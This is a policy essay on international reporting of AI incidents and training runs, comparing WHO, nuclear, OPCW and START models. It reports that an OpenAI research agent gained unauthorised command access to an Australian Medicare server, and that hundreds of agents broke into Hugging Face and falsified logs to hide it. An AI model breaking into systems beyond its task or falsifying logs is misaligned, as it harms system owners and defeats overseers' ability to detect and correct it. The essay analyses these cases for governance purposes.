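The WHO can collect reports from newspapers, doctors or other countries without waiting for a government to notify it. It can then ask the government concerned to confirm them, and that government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the government refuses to cooperate, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries when the danger is great enough.

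The WHO used this power when COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan. Doctors there recognised a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in late December 2019. The WHO learned of it on 31 December from a public notice by the city's health commission and from a disease-monitoring website, not from a notification by China. It asked China for information on 1 January 2020, received some on 3 January and alerted other governments on 5 January. Unofficial reports therefore got the news out within about a week, even though China's reply took longer than the rules allow. But the WHO could not force China to answer fully, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

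### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. It then turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

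| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the Medicare site | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | At most 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the site | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff read the email | 11 September | 84 |
| The agency confirms the flaw and takes the site offline | 15 September | 88 |
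| The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 19 September | 92 |
| The Prime Minister announces it | 24 September | 97 |

Australia's Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell the government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. That count starts on 18 June, the date in California when the agent gained access. Using Australian dates throughout gives 83 days.

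### Detection and disclosure

For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It found out through a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs, then went at least another 29 days without telling Australia.

If a treaty deadline starts when a company learns of a breach, it can directly shorten only the time taken to disclose the breach, not the time taken to discover it. Suppose a treaty had led the United States to give OpenAI three days to tell the US government, which then had one more day to tell Australia. Australia would have known by 16 August, 25 days sooner than it did, but still 58 days after the breach.

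Such a deadline could even make detection slower, since it starts only when a company finds an incident, which gives the company a reason not to look. The health regulations reduce this problem by also requiring countries to maintain disease surveillance. An AI treaty could similarly require governments to make developers check the logs of any agent with internet access within, say, a week of each run. In the Medicare case, that would have cut the total to about 11 days, provided the reviewers recognised the breach. With billions of runs to check, developers would have to use software for much of the work, and it may miss some incidents.

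The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was discovered faster because the company itself noticed it. Nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into its platform during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

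Both companies are American, so the attack might not have triggered a duty between states. But if the victim had been abroad, its government could have sent Washington the times and methods of the attack and asked whether any American developer recognised them. Like the WHO's requests to confirm unofficial reports, such a request would work without an admission from the country responsible. However, it depends on the victim noticing the attack, and Australian officials seem to have known nothing about the Medicare breach until OpenAI wrote to them.

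Some of the delay came after OpenAI sent its email, which went to a public address for security tips that staff checked once a day and that also attracted hoaxes. Andrew Charlton, an Australian assistant minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's did not meet this standard, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. A contact point like those under the nuclear convention would have solved the address problem, but it would not have stopped Services Australia from taking until 19 September to involve the country's AI Safety Institute.

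Companies and governments may both have reasons to delay making an incident public. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework under which it aims to report some incidents publicly within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", with an initial notice "as soon as possible". Publishing a flaw before the owner has repaired it could help other attackers. The security chief at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent.

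However, these reasons don't justify delaying a confidential warning to the victim, only a public announcement. A treaty could require the warning within a few days and leave publication until after the repair. It would also have to specify when the victim's government should warn others, because websites in other countries may have the same flaw.

### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two countries held their first dialogue on AI within their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

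The US and Chinese governments have announced a channel for AI incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text has "AI incidents". Each government described the channel in one sentence that did not define an incident, set a deadline or oblige either side to send a warning. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said either country should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

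The two countries have so far agreed on a means of communication but not on a duty to report. The United States and the Soviet Union also began with a means of communication, the hotline they set up in 1963. It was not until 1971 that they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon.

Even without a duty to report, the channel could help prevent a misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Chinese analysts might see an intrusion from American computers and suspect an attack by the US government. China would have more reason to believe a US warning that the breach was accidental if the warning arrived before Chinese investigators had traced the intrusion themselves, though it would not be proof.

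The US government can send such a warning only if it knows about the breach. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling the other country. California has such a rule and New York's takes effect in January, but under both, companies report to state offices. Triolo also thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how well it protects sensitive information.

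The American announcement called for the next exchange "by November", and the Chinese one "in November". UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had confirmed the 27th. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. It isn't yet clear whether the exchange took place or whether the channel is in use.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included this. Such an oral understanding would be of little use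 for incident reporting, because the official on duty needs to know which events to report.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, doubts the two governments will go much further. He said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support, because China believes it can still catch up in AI. But he thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

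### Severity

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different triggers for a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo suggested that an agent gaining unauthorised access to a website in either country could be enough. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's, since Services Australia rated its impact as low.

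Rules modelled on the nuclear and health treaties would similarly differ on whether the breach had to be reported. A rule modelled on the nuclear convention would probably not have covered it, because the effect on Australia was too small. The four health questions, adapted to AI, would have covered it even if the harm was slight, because two of the answers would be yes. It was unusual for an agent to break into a government website, and the incident had already crossed a border.

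The health model seems better for AI at present, because governments have little experience of which small incidents precede large ones. But it could produce too many notifications. If AI agents broke into foreign websites every week, such breaches would no longer be unusual, and the questions would need revising, as compute thresholds do.

A trigger based on harm also depends on early estimates, which can be badly wrong. Nuclear regulators rate accidents on a scale from 0 to 7, with each step roughly ten times as severe as the last. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident a 4, then raised it to 5 after a week and to 7 after a month. Reporting first and correcting the rating later would be safer than waiting for a reliable rating, provided the government faces no penalty for its first estimate.

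### Near misses

The agent's failed attempt to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare was a near miss. It harmed nobody, but a warning that day might have led other Australian agencies to check their own websites.

Reporting every near miss would be impractical. If a developer reviewed 2 billion runs and one in a million contained a failed break-in, it would have 2,000 to report, and an urgent alert about a real attack could be overlooked among them. Nuclear regulators avoid this problem by using separate systems. The early notification convention covers emergencies, and the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run a confidential system through which countries share lessons from less serious events at power plants.

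Governments of countries with AI developers could compile near misses into a periodic report on what AI agents tried to do, which safeguards stopped them and which almost failed. Rival states are unlikely to exchange much detail, because a description of how an agent nearly got past a safeguard would also help an attacker. Close allies might share more. Even a count of near misses by type would show whether they were becoming more common.

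### Incidents inside a laboratory

Melanie Sisson, also of the Brookings Institution, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government is unlikely to report its own attack, so a reporting duty is better suited to accidents. But many accidents happen in a developer's own tests, and other states may have no obvious claim to be told about those.

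The Medicare breach began during internal research and reached another government's server. If the company had caught the agent while it was still on a sealed test network, nothing would have crossed a border. A nuclear-style duty would not have applied, because it covers only events that affect another state or are likely to. A health-style duty might have applied, because the health regulations cover events of any origin, including a laboratory accident from which a disease could spread.

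Other governments have good reason to want some of this information. If one developer's model learns to get around a common safeguard, other developers' models may soon do the same. But the notification would also reveal what an unreleased model can do, and a developer expecting that disclosure might test less or define its failures narrowly.

A treaty could use a technical boundary, rather than a judgement about harm, to define which incidents require a notification. It could require one whenever an agent reached an outside computer without permission, even if the agent did no damage there, and leave failures inside a sealed network to the periodic report. The boundary would need careful wording, since many tests give agents some access to the internet, and permission to visit a website doesn't include permission to take control of its server.

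## Who would receive AI reports, and what would follow a missing one

No international body collects declarations of AI training runs, so Larkfield's government would have nowhere to send one if it wanted to declare its run. Treaty negotiators would have to choose a recipient, and that choice would largely determine who can read a report, who can question it and what a government risks by not reporting.

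AI reporting could follow one of three existing patterns. Governments could publish notifications for every other member to read, as WTO members do. They could send confidential declarations to an inspectorate such as the OPCW. Or a few powers could report directly to one another, as the United States and Russia did under the START treaties, which limited their long-range nuclear weapons. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two countries exchanged data, inspected each other's sites and sent diplomats, officers and technical experts to a joint commission that worked by consensus.

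| | Open notification (WTO) | Confidential declaration (OPCW) | Direct exchange (START) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the reports | Every member and the public | The secretariat; other members can see a list of sites and some details | The partners |
| Who may question them | Any member, in a committee | The secretariat or any member | The other partner, in a joint commission |
| Who may inspect | Nobody | The secretariat's inspectors | The other partner's inspectors |
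| What a missing report costs | Questions, a place on a public list, perhaps a counter-notification | Questions, then possible loss of rights or referral to the United Nations | The other partner may stop reporting too |

Open notification is cheap to run because the readers do the checking, but Larkfield's competitors would learn its plans a month before it started training. Direct exchange is faster and more private, but it leaves out every country that isn't a partner, including those that a foreign company's AI might harm.

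### What the Uppsala data can support

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, examined which kinds of inspector negotiators have chosen, using a database at Uppsala University that covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 per cent of cases and used inspectors from an international institution in 4.9 per cent. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases. The researchers argue that this share is higher because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and because a government can less easily dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

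These percentages rest on small numbers. If they cover all 99 mechanisms, they must come from 61 mechanisms in two-party treaties, of which 3 used institutional inspectors, and 38 in larger treaties, of which 18 did and 20 did not. Mechanisms in the same treaty also aren't independent, since negotiators who create an inspectorate for one task will probably use it for the next. The evidence is therefore closer to 33 observations than to 99.

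The data also show what negotiators chose, which may differ from what worked. They leave out talks that collapsed over inspections, as well as trade treaties such as the WTO's. They suggest, without proving, that an AI treaty with many members may well need an international inspectorate, while an agreement between only the United States and China would probably rely on mutual inspection.

Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by the parties. All ten clauses that protected satellites and other national surveillance from interference were in two-party treaties, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues think an AI treaty with many parties should protect such surveillance too.

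They propose a new organisation run much like the OPCW, with three layers:

- A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, plus whatever companies volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or a government's request, and the largest sites routinely.
- Some anomalies in computing data would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state having to accuse another.

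The automatic trigger addresses a weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections, which governments must request and never have. But it would need careful calibration, which the researchers leave for later work. If the network monitored 200 large data centres and each had a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week, inspectors would face about 104 false alarms a year.

Inspectors would also be hard to hire. Those at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The proposal came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, and it does not address whether the United States and China would agree to it.

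### Three other proposals

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency with the IAEA's three jobs of setting standards, monitoring compliance and spreading the technology's benefits. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI safety institutes. At first it might only check whether companies had published the safety policies they promised and notified their governments of new models. Inspections of data centres would come much later. The IAEA likewise agreed its model for comprehensive inspections more than a decade after its founding.

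The penalty would come from a second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. Belfield borrows this from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports to states that accept IAEA safeguards. He argues that the threat would remain effective because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive, so a state couldn't avoid the penalty by stockpiling. Only a few governments would have to take part, since the critical suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. A state that came back into compliance could buy chips again.

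Belfield concedes that importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the system, and that it would encourage smuggling and rival chip industries. In September 2024, he considered smuggling fairly insignificant, but Epoch AI's later estimate of large-scale smuggling into China makes that harder to accept. He also thinks China, the second-largest AI power, would probably stay outside the agency, in which case it would not report to anyone.

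The Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues relies more on national bodies. AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it, including military ones. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would report their customers' use of compute to a designated authority. An international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states, but each state would remain responsible for enforcement.

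This would be the easiest of the proposals to build from what already exists. But other governments would depend heavily on the institute in the developer's own country, which may be the only one with the access and security clearance to test the model properly. To encourage states to join, Scholefield and colleagues favour sharing AI's benefits and offering trade advantages. They describe a related idea from the researcher Robert Trager and others, in which an international organisation would certify states, and certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

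The MIRI draft works largely as a direct exchange between the United States and China, although it looks like an inspectorate. Scher and colleagues would have all parties report to a Coalition Technical Body, which would pass everything it received to those two countries unfiltered. The two would also form the initial Executive Council. Any party could query another's conduct, and the other would have to acknowledge the query within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Council could then order more monitoring, call for sanctions or require a state to give up chips.

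Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, a challenge inspection would need the consensus of the Council, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless the Convention's own Executive Council votes to stop it. The proposal partly makes up for the veto by placing inspectors permanently at declared sites and relying on each country's own intelligence. But a challenge inspection would matter most at an undeclared site in the United States or China, where it could be blocked.

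### One missing notice

Suppose a treaty requires 30 days' notice of any run above 10^26 FLOP. Larkfield's run starts on 5 January 2028, so its government should give notice by 6 December 2027, but it sends nothing. On 10 January a former employee tells a foreign government about the run, which will end on 5 February.

Under the WTO pattern, the foreign government sends a written question, and Larkfield's government has no deadline for answering. If the committee next meets in April, members discuss the matter two months after the training run has finished. The foreign government can file a counter-notification, but it may know only the company and the site. The missing report causes Larkfield's government some embarrassment, but Larkfield still has its model.

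An inspectorate modelled on the OPCW could act before the run ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state at most ten days to answer a formal request for clarification, so a reply would be due by 20 January. If the reply was unconvincing, the foreign government could request a challenge inspection the next day. Inspectors who arrived on 22 January would have to be let into the site within 108 hours, by 26 or 27 January. They could confirm that the run was under way, but would need further powers to stop it.

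Under Belfield's agreement, the agency could find the state non-compliant, and chip exports to it would stop. That wouldn't affect this run, because Larkfield already has its 100,000 chips. Larkfield would be at a disadvantage a year or two later, when its competitors had newer ones. If the ministry had simply lost the form, it could file late, and the agency would have little reason to find the state non-compliant.

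If two governments reported directly to each other, a call between officials might resolve a missing report in a day. If it didn't, the joint commission could do nothing without the consent of the government that had failed to report. The other side's main remedy would be to withhold its own notices. Wasil and colleagues describe how this happened under New START, the last of the START treaties. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both said they would keep to the limits on weapons, but neither could check the other's compliance as it had before.

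Under the MIRI draft, the missing notice would matter less than the run itself, which is 110 times larger than the treaty allows. Inspectors at the site should notice the run quickly. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. States may respond to such an attempt with "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. Consequences this severe would make governments take the reporting duty seriously, but a mistaken accusation could start a war.

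### When powerful states resist

Wasil (2024) argues in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that international inspectorates depend on the powers that back them. After the IAEA found Iran in breach, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. IAEA reports showed that Iran complied for a while afterwards, so the deal weakened even though verification was working. OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights, but Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

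AI would be a harder case than either, because the two leading AI powers are permanent members of the Security Council. Each could veto action against itself as well as against a friendly state.

Wasil still thinks such bodies are worth having, because they provide findings that many governments trust. He thinks an agreement only has to hold while researchers learn to control advanced AI, and he mentions periods of 10, 30 or 50 years. His argument is stronger for a reporting duty than for a ban, because an unenforced ban achieves little, while governments can use a report to prepare their own defences. Belfield's chip controls would also avoid the Security Council, because exporters could act alone. But the United States would be the most important exporter, so the controls offer little protection if the missing report is American.

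### Commercial and military secrets

Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The United States later rejected the proposed system, partly on those grounds. An AI developer has at least as much to lose. Under the MIRI draft, a French company would have to open its training code and data to the technical body's staff, and its government would know that the body withheld nothing from the American and Chinese governments.

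The best reply to concerns about secrecy is to ask for less information. A notice of Larkfield's run needs a site, dates and a compute total, none of which would let a rival copy the model. Belfield would limit inspections to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check only a random selection of chips for signs of tampering with the monitoring. If inspectors have to test a model, equipment that reveals only the test's verdict could keep other information about the model secret, provided engineers can make the equipment secure.

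Military secrets are harder to protect during inspections, but rival states have done it. For 13 years, some 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors at the gate of a military data centre could count the chips going in and out. This would show how much computing the site could do but not what it was for, and many governments would probably refuse to reveal more.

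### States with no frontier developers

Most countries have no company like Larkfield, and many already fail to send the WTO a form saying that they have no subsidies. Another treaty would give the same few officials another form to file. The amount of work would depend mostly on how large a chip cluster must be before it has to be registered. Under the MIRI draft, governments would have to register even small clusters, which could mean asking every university and hospital whether it has one. With a threshold of 5,000 chips, many governments would have no clusters to register.

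The secretariat could also do most of the reporting work for governments. Manufacturers would already be reporting their shipments, so it could send each government a list of large deliveries to its territory to confirm or correct. A country with no such deliveries could confirm that in one line. Scher and colleagues propose that only members of the Executive Council pay for the organisation, which would spare other countries that expense.

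These states would want something in return. The IAEA and the OPCW help their members with peaceful uses of nuclear technology and chemistry, and an AI body could offer training or computing time. Access to chips would be a stronger but more coercive incentive. The MIRI draft would normally block chip sales to countries outside the treaty, so a government that wanted chips for its hospitals would have little choice but to join a system in which it had no vote.

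### The United States

The current US government is the most immediate obstacle, because a treaty without the United States would miss many of the most capable models. It has revoked Biden's order on reporting large training runs, and it seems to have little enthusiasm for funding another inspectorate, given its unpaid contributions to the OPCW. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement they propose would give up America's lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist.

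Supporters can reply that a duty to report would not require anyone to slow down. Larkfield's government could declare the run and let it proceed. The United States has spent years demanding that China report its subsidies, and it has agreed to set up a channel with China for AI incidents. If it wants reliable information about Chinese data centres, it will probably have to share some about its own.

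Other governments could start without the United States. The EU already collects information from American developers, and institutes in several countries could agree on a common form. Scher and colleagues suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions only as support grows. A later US administration might then join a working system, although nobody can count on that.

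Scholefield and colleagues think the public and policymakers may act only after they see concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents now. The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's agents are an early test of that idea, and so far they have led to no binding federal reporting duty in the United States.
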